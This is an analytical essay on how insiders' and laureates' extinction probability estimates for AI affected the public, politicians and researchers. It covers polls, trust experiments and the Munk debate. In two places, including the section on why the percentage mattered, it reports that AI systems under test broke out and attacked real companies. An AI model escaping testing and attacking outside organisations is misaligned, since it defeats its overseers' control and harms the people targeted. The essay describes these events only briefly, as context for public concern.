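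A common reply is that a beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without predicting the winning moves. This is a fair answer to doubts that people could lose control of a superintelligence, but it is less convincing for extinction, which requires a particular and very thorough kind of defeat. Marcus's objection is therefore a reason to lower Hubinger's number, but it does much less to weaken Christiano's warning about losing control.

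The engineer Bryan Cantrill was angrier. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) admits that as a first-year student he and some friends walked into a crowded computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading. People panicked, pulled out cables and lost work just before finals, and some refused to believe the students when they confessed. He concludes that because the public has to trust technical experts, those experts must be careful about what they say, since fear spreads faster than evidence. He adds that once enough experts are frightened, their number "becomes its own kind of evidence". Reporters who listed one p(doom) after another encouraged that inference.

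The comparison is unfair to Hubinger in one respect, because Cantrill knew there was no virus and Hubinger seems to believe what he wrote. But sincere experts can cause a needless panic too. Cantrill also argues that engineering takes physical work as well as intelligence, and that robots can't do that work and don't look likely to within the period of the warnings. This is a reason to doubt that machines could wipe people out on their own by 2036. It doesn't address one of the two main dangers in Axios' explainer, people using AI to make weapons, because those people can do the physical work themselves.

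Cantrill also pointed out that Coxon isn't an expert on bioweapons, critical infrastructure or extinction. Gold objected to the percentage itself a day later. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, compared the estimates to a late-night argument in a student dorm, with insiders announcing themselves as "under 10%" or "over 10%" types. But Marshall thought left-leaning critics were too quick to dismiss the warnings as industry hype. He didn't need a probability to take seriously the report that developers were rapidly advancing systems that often did things nobody intended.

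Other writers objected to the rhetoric more than the arithmetic. The computer scientist Newport called it "anti-humanist" and complained that when Hubinger says "AI" he means one specific type of system. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, faulted Coxon for not telling people what to do about the danger. Coxon's only request was that other lab researchers consider calling for "different conditions".

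### Was it marketing?

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and many people suspected a connection with the warnings about AI. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC that some of the warnings could be "PR and marketing", GDN Online reported. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, thinks companies like Anthropic make gloomy claims to bring about regulation that would suit them, Ramkumar explained on PBS. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls AI extinction a story imposed by the industry itself.

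Coxon had anticipated the charge, writing "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Constantin, he told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so he can't use the same defence. But he had also said publicly that the company had no plan for its most dangerous product, which would be an odd claim to make in marketing. Hall noticed this difficulty and said she would plead with investors not to put money into a company with such values.

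Axios replied to the critics that its reporters had been talking with dozens of people inside the companies for months and had heard them grow more frightened. Fear expressed in private is harder to explain as publicity than a public post, but it is only evidence of what insiders believe, and readers have to rely on the reporters' account of it.

Marcus's version of the complaint doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He thinks a decade of talk about extinction has made the leading AI companies richer, because investors put in more money when they hear warnings about a product's power. He doesn't show how much of the investment came from the warnings rather than from what the products could do.

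### The political response

The day after Coxon's post, Darren Jones, a former British minister, wrote to the Labour politician Andy Burnham to call for a multinational AI treaty, citing Hubinger's comments. Gaydio's report of the letter is the clearest evidence of a political effect, but Jones may not have been responding only to the percentage. Hubinger's comments also included the admission about having no plan. The Financial Times had also just reported that Anthropic hadn't given its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute to test before release, which gave a British politician reason to act whatever the odds of extinction.

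Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was arranging a briefing for senators the following week on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Axios presented both as signs of growing alarm, but did not report that Hubinger's number had prompted either. Constantin reported that a senior Pentagon official had dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The nonprofits would have had plenty to cite without the events of September, because leaders had been giving such warnings for years. In 2025, for example, Amodei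 told Axios that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".

### How much did the percentage matter?

The percentage alone can't explain the reaction, because Hinton had been giving one at least as high since 2024. Lichtenberg (2026) asked in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* why this warning had spread when so many others hadn't. Resignations weren't new either, and by paddo's comparison, Leike's announcement had only about 6 million views.

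One difference was that over the summer, AI systems under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out and attacked real companies, so readers had a recent example of what Coxon was warning about. Both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated. Pressure for restrictions was also building before Hubinger gave his number. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, Nolan reports. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that he favoured binding rules that might slow everyone down.

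The share sale probably also helped the story spread, because it gave financial reporters a reason to cover it and sceptics a possible motive to point to. Unlike most earlier resignations, this one drew public agreement from people who still worked at the company.

Comparing Hubinger with Marks gives the best evidence that the percentage had an effect of its own. Both worked at Anthropic, backed Coxon and said AI could cause extinction, but only Hubinger gave odds, and CBS News, Tom's Hardware and others put his estimate in their headlines. The comparison is imperfect because Hubinger also wrote the blunter sentence, with "kill all humans" and an exclamation mark. Without the figure, reporters could still have led with that phrase, or with his admission that Anthropic had no plan.

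## Have the numbers made AI risk claims look more scientific or less?

Hubinger's percentage made headlines, but people can pay attention to a claim without thinking it's scientific. The scientific standing of AI risk here means how far an audience treats it as the product of scientific work rather than opinion, fear or marketing. There are two common accounts of how the laureates' numbers affected that standing. In one, the prestige of Hinton and Bengio, together with a plain figure, made a fringe worry respectable. In the other, figures with no method behind them made the worry look like opinion, while LeCun's dissent kept it looking unsettled.

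Both accounts mix the effect of the numbers with the effects of a laureate speaking and another laureate disagreeing. An experiment could separate these effects by presenting one warning in eight versions, with or without a laureate's name, a percentage and a rebuttal from LeCun. Readers would get a version at random and rate how scientific it seemed. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on the numbers, so the evidence of their effect on the public, policymakers and researchers is all indirect.

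### The Munk debate

The closest thing to a public test was a debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat", and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Beforehand, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the motion and 33 percent disagreed, but 92 percent said they might change their minds.

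Von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system broke down at the end of the evening and the organisers had to ask for votes by email. An early figure put support for the motion at 61 percent, and a reader commenting beneath the post quotes the final tally as 64 percent. Munk Debates reports a three-point swing and lists LeCun and Mitchell as the winners.

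A swing this small could happen without anyone changing their mind. If 35 percent of the motion's supporters and 40 percent of its opponents answered the email, a 67 percent majority would shrink to 64 percent. But the real shift may have been larger, since von Wendt, who sided with Bengio, noticed that a show of hands among the people seated behind the stage was almost a tie.

Each side had a laureate, so the debate can't show how much a laureate's support matters. Tegmark put the risk above 10 percent. LeCun compared it to the risk of being wiped out by an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, or ten million times lower. If hearing this disagreement had made the danger look imaginary, support would probably have dropped by more than three points. But the audience voted on whether the threat exists, so people could have come to think less of the science on both sides without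 changing their vote.

The debate also showed how easily people can attach a percentage to the wrong claim. Von Wendt's summary at first gave Bengio's odds of existential risk as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio replied beneath the post that this was his figure for superhuman AI, and that he had got it from a show of hands among reinforcement-learning researchers at a workshop. Most of them knew little or nothing about AI safety. Casual listeners probably made the same mistake as von Wendt, who was sympathetic and had studied the debate.

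### Experiments on trust

Hinton gives a range and also calls it a wild guess. Experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) suggest that people react differently to these two ways of admitting uncertainty. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw a single figure. Others also saw a range around it, or a statement that it could be "somewhat higher or lower".

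The sentence lowered trust in the number much more than the range did. It lowered trust by 0.75 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The range lowered trust by 0.17, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Three more experiments brought the total to 4,249 participants. The table combines the results of all four.

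| Way of admitting uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The team then ran a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website and found that adding a range to the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested the effect of adding ranges to COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. The ranges may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but did not reduce trust in its source.

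On this evidence, "10 to 20 percent" should reduce trust in Hinton only a little, but "wild guess" should reduce it more because it is far blunter than "somewhat higher or lower". That would be unfortunate, because "wild guess" is the more honest description of where his figure comes from.

But these experiments used official statistics about things people can count or measure, which are very different from p(doom). A statistician can explain the width of the range around an unemployment figure, but Hinton can't do the same for his estimate. Readers saw a number in every version, so the experiments can't show whether giving one is better than giving none. They also didn't show readers eminent experts who disagreed with each other.

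Studies of environmental health risks are somewhat closer to Hinton's case, because they involve estimates of a danger. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25 to 49 percent of participants in several of these studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took it as the opposite. So even if Hinton's range has little effect on average trust, it could make some listeners trust him more and others less.

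The most relevant experiments on AI are by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

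In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the increase was 0.25 points, about 6 percent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They found no consistent evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, which participants consistently thought were more likely than existential catastrophe.

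A warning about extinction can make people take extinction slightly more seriously, at least during a survey. But Hoes and Gilardi measured how dangerous people thought AI was, not how scientific they found the warnings. They also compared whole sets of headlines, so their results can't show the separate effect of a percentage or a famous name.

The missing experiment wouldn't be especially hard to run. With about 1,400 people, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations from the name, the percentage or the rebuttal. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than seven times as many. The experiment would need a larger sample to test whether giving a number helps a laureate but hurts an unknown researcher.

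### What the polls can and can't show

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | ChatGPT and GPT-4 were out; Hinton was still at Google |
| November 2023 | About 43% | Hinton and Bengio had signed the Statement on AI Risk |
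| November–December 2024 | 36% | Hinton had won the Nobel Prize |
| March 2025 | 37% | Hinton had given his range on BBC radio |
| June 2025 | 43% | Hinton had repeated it on CBS |

The first poll had 20,810 respondents. YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 adults that November, and the total of 43 percent is correct only if YouGov listed the answers from most to least concerned. MarketingProfs reports that the late-2024 poll had 1,110 respondents, and that 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned.

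So nearly half of Americans were concerned before either laureate gave his best-known figure. The idea of extinction was already familiar enough for another organisation, Rethink Priorities, to ask 2,444 adults in April 2023 about the risk over 10 and 50 years. The share who were concerned had fallen ten points by the end of 2024, the year Hinton began giving his range and won the Nobel. If prestige and a number make the public take the danger more seriously, the effect was too weak to appear in this polling.

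The fall doesn't show that the numbers backfired, though. People may have been getting used to chatbots, since Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. YouGov's wording is also ambiguous, because someone who says they aren't concerned may think extinction is unlikely or may see no point in worrying about it.

The rise from 37 to 43 percent in spring 2025 fits the first account better, because Hinton gave prominent interviews in those months. YouGov (2025) gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the June poll. If the March poll's was similar, the margin on the difference is nearly 6 points, so the rise is barely distinguishable from noise. The share of people who were very concerned about deepfakes also rose, from 58 to 63 percent, and the share very concerned about dependence on technology rose from 45 to 50. Hinton's percentage has nothing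 to do with either concern, so Americans were probably becoming more negative about AI in general.

Other polls give very different answers depending on what people are asked. In October 2025, 53 percent of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The subheading of Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* dropped the "somewhat" and said most Americans think AI "will destroy humanity one day". Yet Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction likely in a poll from May and June 2026. The two polls put different questions to different groups, so the gap probably doesn't mean that fear of extinction halved in eight months.

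Jain also found that just 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Nearly everyone who thought extinction likely left AI off their list. Unlike Gowers, most of these voters evidently don't treat a probability of extinction as something they might have to act on. Their answers may express unease about AI more than a considered estimate, so the polls are a poor measure of whether people have accepted a scientist's odds.

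Concern was high after the warnings of September 2026. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September. On the same day, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described about two-thirds of respondents as warning of "moderate risk", which sounds much calmer. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival". That wording is milder than YouGov's, so the 30-point gap between June 2025 and September 2026 overstates the change by an unknown amount.

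Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Hinton and Bengio don't run one, so people may trust their warnings more than the same warnings from someone like Amodei. In the same poll, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own, the scenario Hinton and Bengio are best known for. In a survey by Anthropic (2026) of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, the two most common fears, ahead of extinction, were job loss, at 64 percent, and cognitive dependency, at 56.

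### Governments responded to a warning without a number

Governments reacted quickly to the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, although it gave no odds. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". The White House press secretary, when asked about it, said that people had to mitigate AI's risks before they could seize its opportunities. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) recounts that the president of the European Commission also spoke about existential risk in the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit that November.

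The warnings clearly didn't need a percentage to get attention. It is harder to say how much the laureates contributed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed too, and ChatGPT was six months old, so a prime minister had good reason to pay attention even without two Turing Award winners among the signatories. Bengio's influence on governments is easier to see in his UN speech and the International AI Safety Report, but neither relied on a p(doom).

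Percentages have also entered political debate, but the two clearest examples, Lina Khan's 15 percent and the comments by Hubinger that Darren Jones cited, didn't come from laureates. Laureates' figures may well have come up in hearings or reports too, but a citation alone wouldn't show that a figure had changed anyone's mind.

A House of Lords committee took a position somewhere between Bengio's and LeCun's. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. But it couldn't rule out a catastrophe, and noted that there were no early-warning indicators for one. Politicians who had heard eminent scientists contradict each other might well reach this conclusion, but a cautious committee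 might have reached it anyway.

Politicians can ask for precautions without settling the odds of catastrophe. In September 2026, according to Common Dreams, Senator Chris Van Hollen said that the United States needed to "pump the brakes" until it had rules, and called for mandatory safeguards and testing.

Talk of extinction may also crowd out other work in government, even if it doesn't crowd out people's other concerns about AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, regulatory attention and institutions' agendas. Committees have limited time for hearings, so time spent on extinction could leave less for problems such as biased algorithms.

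### What researchers objected to

In a note published with the 2023 statement, its organisers wrote that it was still difficult to speak up about AI's most severe risks, and they hoped the signatures would make it easier. More than a hundred professors of AI signed. Hinton's and Bengio's names may have done more to make them feel able to sign than to convince them of the risk, since a junior researcher who signs below two Turing Award winners is much harder to dismiss as a crank.

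Many people dismissed the warning even though two laureates had signed it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru criticised the focus on AI's own agency, especially by people who had invested billions in the companies building it. Within about a month, the editors of the scientific journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and contrasted them with "serious discussion about actual risks", as Price quotes them.

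Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues that *Nature*'s editors couldn't have had the expertise to be so dismissive. He accepts that there are "major figures on both sides", but thinks that wrongly ignoring a catastrophic risk could do so much harm that setting one aside takes an extremely good case. On this view, LeCun's dissent shows that the question is open, which is a reason to investigate it. People who respect LeCun's judgement should probably still lower their estimate of how likely the danger is.

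Price's main example also shows how a rough number can be useful. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA engineers afterwards, and they put it at about 1 in 100. Neither group had large statistical trials, but the thousandfold gap was a sign that something was badly wrong. If both groups had only called the risk "low", nobody could have seen the gap. Price recognises that the comparison with AI is limited, because the engineers who warned against the launch had designed the part that failed, while nobody has yet designed a superintelligence.

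Hinton and Bengio's warnings had no obvious effect on researchers' own estimates. AI Impacts' surveys in 2022 and autumn 2023 had the same medians, even though both men began to warn of catastrophe between the two. The warnings could still have affected the subject's reputation, since a researcher who privately gave extinction a 5 percent chance in 2022 could have given the same answer a year later and felt much less embarrassed about saying so. But the 2022 median means that the typical respondent didn't think the danger absurd even before the warnings.

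The scientists who have explained why they changed their minds mostly cite reasons other than the numbers. Bengio cites ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Gowers cites a colleague's career change and the arguments themselves. One commenter on von Wendt's post moved towards Bengio's view after the debate but complained about Tegmark's appeals to authority, a hint that relying on prestige can put people off. These are only anecdotes, and people don't always know what persuaded them.

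Sceptics mostly object to the arguments behind the number. Mitchell called the warnings ungrounded speculation. On the machine-learning podcast MLST, Tim Scarfe and David Foster criticised Tegmark for giving no credible mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field asked AI experts to name the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all", and another was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". All of these objections would still stand if Hinton had left the percentages out of his interviews.

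Another post about the debate, *Munk AI debate*, suggests that Mitchell wanted a quantitative model already tested against data. It responds with the example of astronomers who see a fleet of alien spaceships approaching. They would have no such model, but they would still be wrong to call the danger "obviously negligible". This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the lack of a model as proof of safety. It doesn't help much with the disagreement with Mitchell, who doesn't think AI poses a comparable threat.

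Pearl and O'Donovan's team do object to the numbers themselves, but Pearl shows that someone can reject other people's percentages without rejecting their warning.

LeCun's dissent is only one reason the field looks unsettled. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 272 experts a list of 24 AI risks and asked them to pick the three that concerned them most over five years. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8 percent of them. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have been picked by 12.5 percent. The experts have no agreed ranking of these risks.

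### ChatGPT and other explanations

The order of events is a problem for both accounts. Sunak and the White House responded to the statement in spring 2023, and Mitchell and *Nature*'s editors dismissed the danger as speculation that June. Bengio gave his 20 percent estimate in July, and Hinton settled on 10 to 20 percent in 2024. So their best-known numbers can't have caused the initial respect or the initial scorn. They could have added to either one later, for example by giving Huang a figure to attack in 2026.

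ChatGPT is the most obvious rival explanation for the respect given to AI risk claims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT created the interest and investment in AI, which then led people to worry about extinction, than that talk of extinction created the hype and investment. The same reasoning applies to the laureates. ChatGPT helped to change Bengio's mind and directly alarmed many members of the public, so both could have become worried at about the same time even if the public had never heard of him.

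Hinton's Nobel Prize makes the effect of his estimate hard to isolate. The committee announced the prize in October 2024, and two months later he told BBC radio that the odds of catastrophe were 10 to 20 percent. Any extra attention the figure received could have come from the prize. AI systems also kept improving, so people had more reason to worry each year regardless of what the laureates said.

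By September 2026 there were even more possible explanations for public concern about AI. AI agents had broken into real companies that summer, and the Quinnipiac University Poll introduced its results by referring to recent warnings about rogue agents. Americans had also been turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centers "long before extinction entered the mainstream conversation", as Axios put it. A poll respondent who said that month that AI might threaten human survival could have been thinking of Hinton's odds, the break-ins or higher electricity bills.
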